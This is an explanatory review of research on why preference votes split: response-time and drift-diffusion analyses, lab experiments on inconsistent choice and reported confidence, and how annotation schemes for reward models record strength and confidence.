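People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this regularity in *Time will tell*. They first show that choice shares don't even reveal which option has the higher average value unless we assume something about the distribution of errors.

Their example has a 60–40 split. Someone chooses between 1 for certain and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from day to day, and they take the safe option on 60% of days. But when they prefer the lottery, they often prefer it strongly. If we set the utility of the safe option to 1, the utility of the lottery ranges from about 0.2 to 3.3, with an average of 1.05. The lottery is therefore slightly better on average, even though the person chooses the safe option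 more often.

Response times can rule out this kind of reversal. Suppose the time each vote takes depends only on the size of the perceived difference, and larger differences produce faster votes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that A has at least as high an average value as B if, at every moment after the question appears, at least as many votes have gone to A as to B. If A is also strictly ahead at some moment, its average value is strictly higher. The condition works because the earliest votes come from the largest perceived differences. If A is never behind, differences above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B.

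In the lottery example, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery. The safe option therefore fails the condition despite its 60% share, and the theorem correctly does not imply that it is preferred.

The theorem doesn't require us to know the distribution of errors or exactly how perceived difference relates to time. But it only shows which option is better. With normal errors, both the summaries and the medical answers satisfy the condition, so the theorem gives the same result for both pairs.

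A second theorem in *Time will tell* comes closer to what we need. It assumes symmetric errors and uses a percentile of the response times. For a 60% share, this is the time by which two-thirds of A's votes have arrived. Those votes make up 40% of the total, the same as B's share. Because the errors are symmetric, perceived differences above twice the value gap are exactly as common as those below zero. The vote that arrives at that time must therefore come from a perceived difference of twice the value gap.

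The perceived differences at this point are 0.2 for the summaries and 2 for the medical answers, so the two-thirds mark should come sooner for the medical answers. The theorem compares pairs that share an option, but the same reasoning ranks the value gaps of any two pairs, provided a given perceived difference produces the same response time in both. That is a strong condition here, because medical answers may take longer to read, and evaluators may hesitate over them because they know they understand little pharmacology.

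There is evidence that people hesitate in this way. In *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice*, Lee and Usher (2021) pooled four studies in which 191 participants rated foods, reported how certain they were of each rating, and then chose between foods. When they were less certain of their ratings, they chose less consistently and took longer. If the same happens with medical answers, people could easily take longer to choose between the pair whose values are uncertain.

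### Drift-diffusion models

Researchers need a model of how a decision unfolds to get more than a ranking out of response times. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and fluctuates. On average it moves towards the better option at a rate called the drift, which is proportional to the value gap. The evaluator chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary, and B when it reaches a lower boundary at the same distance from zero. Distant boundaries represent a cautious evaluator, who decides slowly but makes fewer mistakes.

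In the basic version,

choice share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × boundary × drift / noise variance))

average decision time = boundary × (2 × choice share − 1) / drift.

The share has the Bradley–Terry form, with a score difference of 2 × boundary × drift / noise variance. The average time gives a second equation, but there are three unknowns. Multiplying the drift, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise all by 10 changes neither the shares nor the times. Researchers therefore have to fix one of the three by convention. Lee and Usher usually set the boundary to 1, while many others set the noise to 1.

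To see what the times add, suppose evaluators split 60–40 on two pairs but take an average of 30 seconds on one and 120 seconds on the other. With the noise set to 1, the drift is 0.037 for the fast pair and 0.018 for the slow one, and the boundaries are 5.5 and 11. Evaluators had weaker evidence on the slow pair and reached the same split only by being more cautious.

But a drift calculated with the noise set to 1 is the drift divided by the noise, so it can be small because the value gap is small or because the noise is large. Response times separate the evaluator's caution from the quality of the evidence. Both readings of a 60–40 split are about the quality of the evidence, so this separation can't be used to distinguish them.

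The model's predictions for the example pairs depend on how evaluators adjust their caution. If the boundary is the same in units of value for both pairs, votes on the medical answers should arrive ten times as fast, because the drift is ten times as large. If evaluators set the boundary ten times as far away for the medical answers and the noise has ten times the standard deviation, votes on both pairs take the same time.

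Lee and Usher's food data count against a simple model in which uncertainty only adds noise, since extra noise would make people decide faster. The best-fitting version divides each option's value by the uncertainty about it before comparing the two. Greater uncertainty then usually reduces the drift, so choices between options of uncertain value can be slow for the same reason as choices between options close in value.

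### Choosers who do not know how large the difference is

A constant boundary suits someone who knows how far apart the options are but not which is better. Evaluators rarely know how far apart they are. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), by Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, models a chooser who is uncertain about the size of the difference as well. It is an early version of a paper they published in 2018. The chooser learns about both options over time and incurs a penalty for each further moment of thought. If the evidence is still inconclusive after a long time, the chooser infers that the options are probably close and that more thought is not worthwhile. The boundary therefore moves inward over time, so later choices rest on weaker evidence.

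As a result, quick choices are more accurate than slow ones. In the basic model, by contrast, the boundary is constant, and a choice after 5 seconds is as likely to be right as one after 50. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to choosers who also decide which option to learn about at each moment, and finds that earlier choices are still at least as accurate as later ones.

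In a 60–40 split, a slow evaluator may conclude that two options are close in value when the evidence is only poor. An evaluator who rereads two medical answers without finding a clear reason to prefer either might decide that they are about equally good. Even if one answer were much better, neither the delay nor the evaluator's own report would show it.

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of moves in a board game, finds that the predicted pattern holds outside the laboratory, where players make their best moves sooner. The paper attributes this to strong signals, which can come from a larger difference between moves, less noise, or both.

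### Response times in reward learning

Since 2024 several groups have used drift-diffusion models to learn rewards from comparisons. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) divides the average choice, coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, by the average decision time. In the model this ratio equals the value gap divided by the boundary. In simulations based on three real datasets, an algorithm that also used decision times misidentified a person's favourite option less often than one that used only choices.

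The improvement comes mainly from lopsided pairs. When nearly everyone chooses A, the votes can't show whether A is much better or overwhelmingly better, but the speed of the votes can. For a single pair with the boundary set to 1, the model's formulas imply that adding response times improves the estimate about as much as collecting 3% more votes at a 60–40 split, and about as much as collecting ten times as many votes at 99–1. So even if the model is true, response times help least at the splits we are concerned with.

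In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a training method that tolerates moderate errors in the estimated times. In simulations and in a task with preferences between images, it outperformed standard training on votes. Their main analysis sets both the noise and the boundary to 1. If the boundary is unknown, their method learns rewards divided by the boundary. They also point out that recorded times include the time taken to perceive the options, which for text may depend on the text.

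*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that must adapt to a new person's preferences from a few examples. Votes alone are not always enough for this, but votes and response times together are, if the noise is 1 and the boundary is ½ for everyone.

Instead of assuming the boundary, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the fastest responses, which depend little on people's preferences. The annotators are anonymous, have different tastes, and may each vote only once. Suppose most of them slightly prefer A and a minority strongly prefer B. A can win the vote even if B has the higher average value, but the minority should answer faster. Votes alone determine only the product of boundary and drift. The paper proves that votes and response times together identify the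 average value gap if all annotators have the same boundary.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, trying to recover the participants' average preferences from a pooled, anonymous sample. On a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, their method reached about 0.998, while the Bradley–Terry model levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The measure reflects how people weigh money against delay but ignores scale, so it would give the same result if all the estimated value gaps were ten times too large. The averages they tried to recover also came from Bradley–Terry fits to each participant's choices, so the test had no independent measure of value.

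All four methods set the noise to 1. To the extent that their assumptions hold, they can correct for differences in taste or caution, but an annotator who can't judge the medical answers will still look like one who sees two answers of similar quality.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use only the order of response times, without the drift-diffusion formulas. They assume that an annotator's preference is probably stronger in comparisons the annotator answers faster. They compare times only within one annotator's work, which removes differences in speed between people. In simulations, the method matched the performance of the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data.

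Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether real response times signal preference strength, using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four annotations for each pair. The times were not a useful signal, possibly because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which took up much of the time. Agreement among the four annotators worked better and raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3 percentage points. But agreement is a form of choice share, so it reflects only the standardized gap.

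### Choices from larger menus

Besides near-equality and noise, a split may also occur because the evaluator has no ranking of the two options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, show how choices from several menus can distinguish this from indifference. Their method considers only whether people ever choose an option, not how often.

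In a variant of the grieving-user example, an evaluator compares three replies: a warm one, an informative one, and a copy of the informative one that omits a useful detail. The evaluator always prefers the full informative reply to the copy, but splits 50–50 when the warm reply is paired with either of the others. Given all three, the evaluator chooses the warm reply half the time and the full informative reply the other half.

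Indifference can't explain this. If the warm reply were exactly as good as each informative reply, the two informative replies would be equally good, but the evaluator always prefers one of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that in such a case it is more reasonable to suppose that the person can't decide how the warm reply compares with the others. They describe the small-improvement test similarly, saying that an indecisive person may prefer an option plus a few dollars to the option alone, but still not prefer the improved option to the alternative.

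They prove that two conditions characterize choices that could come from indifference alone:

- If people sometimes choose an option from a large menu, they sometimes choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- If people sometimes choose option X over option Y, and sometimes choose Y from a larger menu that also contains X, they sometimes choose X from that menu.

The poorer copy violates the second condition because the evaluator sometimes chooses it over the warm reply and sometimes chooses the warm reply from the full menu, but never chooses the copy from that menu.

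For choices that could come from indecisiveness, Ok and Tserenjigmid keep the first condition and weaken the second. The weaker condition requires people to sometimes choose X from a menu only if, in pairs, they sometimes choose X over every option they sometimes choose from that menu. The poorer copy always loses to the full informative reply, so the evaluator's choices satisfy this condition even though the evaluator never chooses the copy from the menu.

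These tests assume that people never choose an option they consider worse, so a single careless click can change the result. They also require knowing that some choices never happen, but evaluators might still choose an option 3% of the time even if it gets none of 100 votes.

The problem is more serious for noisy votes, because if every option sometimes wins in every menu, all the conditions hold automatically and the choices count as indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that even a 99–1 split can pass, although it would be strange to call someone who chooses that way indifferent. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models give every option a share above zero, so data that follow them can never fail the test.

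A clear pattern like the one for the three replies rules out near-equality as the whole explanation. But it could also come from an evaluator who has a ranking and perceives it poorly. The moderate utility model allows this if the two informative replies are close together and the warm reply is far from both, as with the bicycles and the pony.

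## Laboratory experiments on inconsistent choice and reported confidence

To test whether closeness in value and noise can vary separately in people, an experimenter has to measure at least one of them using more than the choices. In experiments with snacks or household products, researchers usually ask participants how much they like each item and how certain they are of that rating. In experiments with lotteries, researchers know the payoffs and probabilities because they set them.

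A confidence rating measures how sure someone is that they chose the better item, which is different from how sure they are of one item's value. Someone may have only a vague idea how much they would like a durian pastry and still be confident that they would prefer chocolate.

### Certainty about an item's value

Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, first tested whether reported certainty was related to noise in people's ratings. They asked 37 students to rate 200 snacks from 1 to 100, and then to rate them all two more times, which the students had not been told to expect. After each rating, the students reported their certainty on a six-step scale. They gave steadier ratings to snacks they were more certain about, but the relationship was weak, with a median correlation of −0.245 between certainty and the variance of the ratings.

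In a second study, 50 online participants rated 150 snacks and then chose from 100 pairs that the students had tended to rate similarly. Each extra point of difference in the ratings raised the log-odds of choosing the higher-rated snack by 0.077 when participants were less certain than usual about the two snacks, and by 0.119 when they were more certain. On these averages, a difference of about 5 points would give a 60–40 split at low certainty and a 65–35 split at high certainty. We would expect this pattern if noise matters separately from the value gap, but the p-value was 0.108, so the difference between low and high certainty could easily be chance.

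Lee and Coricelli also noticed that participants reported high certainty about some ratings near the middle of the scale and low certainty about others. A participant may rate a snack 50 because they know it is mediocre or because they have no idea how good it is. A single rating can therefore be ambiguous in the same way as a 60–40 split.

*Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (Frömer, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In one of their two studies, 31 participants rated consumer products from 0 to 10, reported their certainty from 1 to 5, and then made up to 240 choices between two products. Their choices followed their ratings more closely when they were more certain about both products (p = 0.019).

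The researchers also varied how long participants saw each product. The two products in a pair alternated on the screen, one for about half a second at a time and the other for about a fifth of a second. Participants were more likely to choose the product they saw for longer if both had high ratings, and less likely to choose it if both had low ratings. The same thing happened in the other study, which had 30 participants. So two products with equal ratings can get unequal choice shares just because people have more information about one of them.

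Frömer and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model in which participants start by assuming that a product is about average and revise that estimate as they learn more. Good and bad products that they barely see therefore seem closer to average than they are. Low certainty had the same effect as a short viewing time. A model in which low certainty only adds noise couldn't reproduce this effect.

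Poor information can therefore change the perceived gap as well as the noise scale. If evaluators understand one response better than the other, they may discount the two by different amounts, which can move the choice share in either direction.

Ratings are an imperfect measure of value because they contain errors too. Someone who is unsure about two snacks may rate them 60 and 55 today, and 56 and 58 tomorrow. Their choices will match today's ratings less often even if choosing adds no noise of its own. Some of the apparent noise in these studies could therefore come from the ratings. Lotteries partly avoid this problem, since the experimenter knows what they pay and can repeat the same choice.

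### Lotteries with similar differences in expected value

Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries. Besides the consecutive repetitions described earlier, they asked each question three times with other questions in between. The table shows, for four of the questions, how many students changed their answer at least once in these spaced repetitions. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

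| Choice | Difference in expected value (tokens) | Students who gave mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 103 for certain, or 98 for certain | 5 | 0% |
| Equal chances of 17 and 18, or 17 for certain | 0.5 | 6% |
| Equal chances of 23 and 30, or a 75% chance of 5 and a 25% chance of 31 | 15 | 3% |
| Equal chances of 10 and 90, or equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56 | 5.5 | 45% |

Closeness in value can't easily explain the last row, where the difference in expected value is eleven times as large as in the second row, yet far more students gave mixed answers. The two lotteries may have been close in value for some students, because the option with the higher expected value is also much riskier. But if the noise scale were the same for every question, most of the students who gave mixed answers would have had to value these two very different lotteries within a few cents of each other.

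In the first two rows, one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens, which economists call dominance. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, found the same thing when they repeated the choice between 103 and 98 with 103 students in Zurich. Only four students gave mixed answers, although half of them did so on other pairs where the estimated difference in utility was about as small.

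They acknowledge that this is a problem for models that add the same kind of noise to every option's utility. They suggest that models do better if they let a person's attitude to risk fluctuate, because no attitude to risk makes 98 tokens better than 103. In such models, a comparison is noisier when the options differ more in risk, which resembles the moderate utility model, where the noise scale depends on how different the options are.

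### Evidence for closeness

When neither option dominates the other, closeness in value seems to matter, but researchers disagree about how much. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that differences in expected utility did little to predict which questions got mixed answers, and that mixed answers depended instead on whether a question was "hard", meaning that neither lottery was clearly better.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the design could not separate noise from near-equality in value. The lotteries differed in expected value by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy questions and by 0 to 7.25 in the hard ones, so every hard question was also a close one. The original researchers had also used a pilot to pick hard questions that split choices about evenly and took a long time to answer. Since near-equality and noise both produce even splits, classifying a question as hard doesn't show which one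 was responsible.

To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added 30 pairs of lotteries, most of them with intermediate differences. The Zurich students chose from each of 37 pairs four times in random order, and the researchers used 20 other choices to estimate each student's attitude to risk. On average, students gave mixed answers on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy ones. Across the 37 pairs, the average difference in expected utility had a correlation of 0.71 with the average consistency of choices.

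That relationship between averages is strong, but for individual students and pairs, the estimated difference in utility accounted for only about 5% of the variation in consistency. In the seven pairs taken from the earlier experiment, it accounted for 8%, and adding labels for hard and dominated pairs raised this to 25%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think the "hard" label is a cruder measure of closeness, but it would be odd for a cruder measure to predict so much better. Either the utility estimates are poor, or the hard pairs were also harder to compare.

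Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, ran a similar experiment with 109 students in Rome. Here the easy and hard questions overlapped in their differences in expected value, and whether a question was labelled easy or hard had much less effect on how often students changed their answers. When the repetitions were far apart, students gave a different answer from their initial one in 34% of easy trials and 38% of hard ones.

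They attribute most of this switching to conflict between attributes, as when one lottery has a better chance of the top prize but a higher risk of paying nothing. They also write that closeness in expected value plays no role, but their results don't fully support this. Closeness has no effect in one of their regressions, but in the two that include attribute conflict, students switched more when expected values were closer (p < 0.001 in both).

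The evidence that conflict matters also has a weakness. Switching is most common when there is conflict and the student picks the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. If students usually start with the safer lottery, almost any switch will be to the riskier one, whatever the reason. Still, the simplest interpretation of the data is that both factors matter and that conflict makes comparisons noisier.

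### Halving the payoffs

In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to change how close the options were in value. They showed 225 online participants the same 37 pairs of lotteries twice, once with the original payoffs and once with a 50% tax on every payoff. Participants could pick a lottery or let a free coin toss decide. The tax raised the share of coin tosses from 4.66% to 5.48%, or about 0.3 extra tosses per participant over 37 choices. The increase is small but statistically clear (p < 0.001), and the researchers conclude that people randomize more when they are closer to indifference.

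A coin toss is not an inconsistent choice, though, and the tax also makes tossing cheaper. Tossing a coin instead of picking the better lottery loses, on average, half the difference in value between the two. If one lottery is worth 60 pence more than the other, the toss costs 30 pence before the tax and 15 pence after it. Someone who finds choosing tiresome might therefore toss more often under the tax, even if they can tell just as well which lottery is better.

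Some of the results support this. In the easy pairs, the tax raised the share of tosses from 4.2% to 8.7%. In the hard pairs without the tax, participants tossed only 4.7% of the time, even though the lotteries in those pairs were closer in expected value than those in any easy pair with halved payoffs. If closeness alone determined how often participants tossed, they would have tossed more in the hard pairs without the tax than in the easy pairs with it.

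If the researchers had measured choice shares instead, halving the payoffs could not have distinguished a smaller value gap from greater noise. For both the summaries and the medical answers, halving the value gap while leaving the noise unchanged lowers the standardized gap from 0.25 to 0.125 and the choice share from 60% to 55%. Doubling the noise instead would also give 55%. The bonus of known value can distinguish the two because it adds a known amount to the gap, whereas the tax multiplies an unknown gap by a known factor.

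The tax can answer a different question, which is whether noise depends on the stakes. If the value gap halves, then

noise scale after / noise scale before = ½ × (standardized gap before / standardized gap after).

If the standardized gap also halves, the noise hasn't changed. If it stays the same, the noise has halved too.

Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 Caltech students to choose three times in a row between the two lotteries in the last row of the table above, with payoffs multiplied by ten. Half of the students gave mixed answers, compared with 45% in the original experiment when the repetitions were consecutive.

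To see how surprising this is, suppose every student had the same standardized gap. A student who picks one lottery 82% of the time will give mixed answers to three questions 45% of the time. That corresponds to a standardized gap of 0.9. With ten times the payoffs and the same noise, it would be 9, and practically nobody would waver. Real students differ from each other, so the drop would be less extreme, but it should still be large. Either noise grows roughly in proportion to the payoffs, or the students weren't making errors in the first place. (With only 26 students from a different university, a moderate drop could also have gone unnoticed.)

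### Deliberate randomizing

Agranov and Ortoleva favour the view that people change their answers on purpose. One piece of evidence is how quickly students answered repeated questions. When the same hard question came up three times in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds after that, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. They seem not to have thought about the lotteries again, so new errors of judgment are a less likely explanation for the changed answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people also speed up as they become familiar with a question, and that new noise could still affect each decision.

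In addition, 29% of the students paid a token at least once to have a coin decide between two lotteries. Someone who only wants the highest expected value would never do this, however unsure they are, because they could pick one at random for free.

In their third experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues varied the price of the toss for 221 online participants. They offered each of the seven pairs from the earlier experiment four times with a coin toss and four times without.

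| Price of a coin toss | Share of choices in which participants tossed |
|---|---|
| Free | 11.9% |
| £0.10 | 5.9% |
| £0.30 | 3.8% |
| £0.50 | 3.8% |

Three-quarters of the participants never paid for a coin toss. Without the coin, participants gave mixed answers on 32% of pairs, so inconsistency was much more common than paid randomizing. More inconsistent participants were not noticeably more likely to toss the coin.

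The Zurich experiment more directly tested whether students chose inconsistently to get a mixture of the two lotteries. After making their repeated choices, students could fill an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the lotteries, and a draw from the urn would determine which lottery they got. If they had been mixing deliberately, a student who put in three balls for A and one for B should have earlier chosen A three times out of four. Students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, and the proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those cases.

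We shouldn't expect a perfect match, even from students who were randomizing on purpose. If each student had chosen independently every time with the probabilities in their urn, about 41% of cases would have matched. The same choice would have appeared all four times in 25% of cases, but it did so in 61%. So most students who wanted a mixture when they could have one had not been mixing their choices before.

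The two groups of researchers may both be right about their own tasks. Many people deliberately vary their answers when they know the same question is coming three times in a row, but most inconsistency seems to be unplanned when the repetitions are far apart. In the third experiment, 90% of participants noticed that some pairs came up repeatedly, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent.

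Adeney also concludes in favor of noise, although the margin is smaller than it first appears. In the main version of the experiment, participants used a slider to mix two lotteries, then used it again to mix one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Someone who likes mixtures should keep the mixture and give the original lottery no weight, while someone whose slider settings reflect a noisy preference should lean towards the same lottery both times.

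About 76% of the mixtures fit the noise account, but 69% would have fit it if participants had set the second slider at random. The evidence against a taste-for-mixtures account is more convincing, because only 15% of the mixtures fit it, compared with the 18% that random settings would produce.

Participants could also decline to choose and receive a random mixture instead, which Adeney treats as a sign that they don't know what they prefer. They declined about 9% of the time, and hardly more often when the two lotteries had the same expected value (9.9%) than when they didn't (8.6%). So this kind of uncertainty doesn't seem to be the same thing as closeness in value. Adeney regards the 9% figure as a lower bound, partly because people tend to prefer answering a question to skipping it.

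What the experiment calls noise could still come from either source in the example pairs.

### What a confidence rating measures

If evaluators knew how noisy their own impressions were, low confidence would be a sign of noise, and confidence ratings could distinguish the summaries from the medical answers. Suppose that after each choice, the Bayesian evaluators from the earlier example report their credence that they picked the better option. Their reports would average about 74% for the summaries and 58% for the medical answers, even though they split 60–40 on both.

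This only works if people report less confidence when their impressions are noisier. Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*. Their 33 participants rated foods twice, without knowing in advance about the second round, then chose between pairs of foods and rated their confidence in each choice. The researchers used the variability of the two ratings to measure how precisely a participant perceived a food's value, and counted a choice as consistent if the participant picked the food with the higher average rating.

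| | Effect on consistency | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger difference in value | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| More variable ratings | −0.15 | 0.01 (not reliable) |
| Higher total value of the two foods | 0.01 (not reliable) | 0.28 |

The effects are in standardized units, but the two columns come from different kinds of regression, so numbers are comparable only within a column. Variable ratings made choices less consistent but didn't make participants less confident. Participants were more confident when they liked both foods, though this had no effect on how consistently they chose. Someone choosing between two favourite desserts may feel sure of the choice because either would be a treat.

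Brus and colleagues also used a model to separate noise in perceiving each food's value from noise that arises later, when people compare the two foods. Confidence did reflect the later noise, so people seem to notice when a comparison feels difficult but not when their impressions of the foods are unreliable.

Lee and Coricelli found that participants were more confident in a choice when they had been more certain about the two snacks (p = 0.016), although the difference in ratings had an effect about four times as large. The link between certainty and confidence could come from liking, because participants were also more certain about snacks they liked and the analysis didn't control for the total value of the pair. Another reason for doubt is that only certainty about the chosen snack predicted confidence. If confidence tracked the noise in the comparison, uncertainty about the rejected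 snack should have affected it too.

Benedetto De Martino and colleagues studied a related question in 2013, using people's confidence in their own bids for items. According to Lee and Coricelli, De Martino's team suggested that this confidence should affect how strongly a difference in value influences the accuracy, speed and confidence of a choice. This prediction is reasonable for accuracy. For confidence in the choice, the later results suggest that researchers first need to rule out the effect of liking both options.

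### Strength of preference and imprecise preferences

Researchers can also ask people how strongly they prefer the chosen option, rather than how sure they are. Butler and colleagues studied the validity of such measures. The answers can be hard to interpret because a person who says "slightly better" may mean that the value gap is small, or may be toning down a stronger claim because they are unsure of it. Bayesian evaluators who report their best estimate would automatically give a smaller gap when they are less sure, which is why they estimated a smaller gap for the medical answers than for the summaries in the earlier example.

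Other experiments ask participants about imprecision directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Robin Cubitt and colleagues asked participants how precise their preference between two lotteries was. They also describe an experiment by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber in which participants marked the bounds within which they were certain of their choices.

Bounds can be more informative than a confidence rating if they are in units of money. Suppose two people compare a lottery with various amounts of cash, and both would switch from the lottery to the cash at about £10. One is unsure only between £9.50 and £10.50, and the other between £4 and £16. If we offer them £9.80, the lottery is worth about 20 pence more than the cash to both, but the second person's range of doubt is twelve times as wide. The difference between the switching point and the cash offered estimates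 the value gap, and the width of the range roughly indicates the noise scale in the same unit.

The method depends on people using the word "unsure" in the same way and knowing how imprecise their preferences are. The results on confidence give us reason to doubt that they know this. A range can also have other causes. In a later experiment, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva measured the range of values over which people preferred to randomize. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledged that imprecise preferences could explain these ranges without any taste for randomizing.

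### From snacks and lotteries to paid annotation

Participants in these experiments mostly chose things for themselves, and often received one of their choices at the end. Paid annotators judge responses that someone else will use. This difference makes some of the findings less relevant to annotators and others more relevant.

Hedging probably matters less for annotators. A student who alternates between a safe lottery and a risky one may be spreading their risk, but an annotator has no stake in the response. But an annotator also loses nothing by picking the worse answer unless someone checks the work. If people choose at random more often when less is at stake, as the tax experiment may indicate, annotators could be tempted to click on either response when a comparison is tedious.

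The lab experiments differ from the medical example mainly in where the errors come from. In the lab, researchers usually detect noise by repeating a question and seeing whether the same person changes their answer. That would miss much of the noise in the medical example, because an annotator who believes that confident-sounding answers are more likely to be right may choose the wrong answer four times out of four. Their errors would show up only in comparison with other annotators or an expert, so consistency is weak evidence that an annotator can judge the pair.

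People almost never waver between 98 and 103 tokens, and few waver when the difference is only half a token. This finding on dominance may well carry over to text. If it does, evaluators who notice that only one of two otherwise identical summaries gives the hearing date should nearly all choose that summary. A 60–40 split on such a pair would suggest that many evaluators overlooked the date or didn't think it was useful.

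The results on food suggest that annotators might report high confidence when both responses are good and low confidence when both are poor, even if the difference in quality is the same. People who can't tell which of two fluent medical answers is dangerous could then still report high confidence. Judging quality is a different task from choosing food, so this needs testing. But Brus and colleagues point to earlier studies of perceptual tasks, which have right answers, as the medical comparison does. In those studies, people relied on the strength of the evidence without directly considering how uncertain it was.

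Annotation teams could run a test modeled on the viewing-time experiment, in which Frömer and colleagues changed how much people knew about the products without changing the products. A team could give half of its annotators a short reference sheet on drug interactions before they compare the medical answers. If the share of these annotators choosing the more popular answer is well above 60%, the other annotators lacked the knowledge to see a difference between the answers. If it stays near 60%, the answers may be close in value, or the sheet may have left out what the annotators needed to know.

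## Annotation records: what confidence and strength ratings capture

Annotation teams often ask for a confidence rating or a strength rating along with each vote, and the two can differ a lot. An annotator who knows lithium is a risky drug, but not whether ibuprofen interacts with it, can see that the two medical answers contradict each other about safety. They could reasonably say that one answer is much better but that they don't know which.

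### How the wording has changed

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large project in which paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers judged some of the same pairs, then set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected the labeler's choices to match their own 80% of the time. A rating of 7 could therefore count as high confidence from a cautious labeler but not from a bolder one.

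In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta collected comparisons for its language models of that name. Annotators picked a response and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both readings of a 60–40 split. An annotator who finds two summaries almost identical would choose it, and so would one who has no idea which of two medical answers is right. Touvron and colleagues call the responses in these pairs similar, which describes only the first case.

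In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had Nvidia's annotators rate one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, scored from −3 to 3. The annotators had no label for equal responses or for being unsure. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result, so ratings of −1, −1 and 1 became 0. In a chart of the data, 0 means that the responses are equally good, but when they explain why they left these pairs out of training, they say that a near-zero average indicates "low-confidence preferences". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same three labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for a dataset more than four times as large.

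Researchers were using both kinds of question in 2026. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point strength scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side and "about the same" in the middle. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked annotators to compare two conversations between a customer and an AI agent. Annotators had to pick one and then rate their confidence as 0 for a guess, 1 for leaning or 2 for certain. This is clearer than the Llama 2 scale because annotators don't have to use a strength rating to express doubt. But a "guess" could still mean that the conversations seem equally good or that the annotator can't judge them.

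Even a rating called "confidence" may measure something else. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pieces of generated music and gave a confidence score from 1 to 5 on each of two criteria, musicality and how well the music follows the prompt. For musicality, the instructions define confidence as the perceived "quality gap", so the score is a strength rating. For prompt following, a score of 1 covers both ambiguous prompts and pieces the annotator can't tell apart.

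None of these protocols asks both questions about the same choice.

### What strength ratings predict

Touvron and colleagues checked how often their reward models picked the same response as the annotator. The table gives results for two models, each tested on the kind of data it was built for.

| Annotator's label | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
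| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Strength ratings clearly carry information about how predictable a vote is, but not the same information for helpfulness and safety. Even the helpfulness model matched 89.9% of the "significantly better" votes on safety, a higher share than it matched on helpfulness. Perhaps annotators' judgments of helpfulness are noisier at the same perceived gap, or perhaps annotators reserve the label for larger gaps when they judge safety, where one response may be dangerous.

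HelpSteer2 provides better evidence that the ratings reflect a perceived difference in quality. Before comparing two responses, annotators scored each one separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference, and 93% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points. When the two scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison picked up differences that the separate scores missed.

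But the same people gave both ratings. Someone who trusts the wrong medical answer would give it a high helpfulness score and also call it "much better", so the two ratings would agree even though both were wrong.

### An audit of HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strength ratings from some annotators predict which response another annotator will favour. They hid one annotator's judgment at a time, kept only the cases where all the remaining annotators favoured the same response, and sorted these cases by the remaining annotators' average strength rating.

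| Average strength of the other ratings | Hidden votes | Hidden annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the high and low groups was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 4.3. In a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 hidden votes, the difference was 4.2 points.

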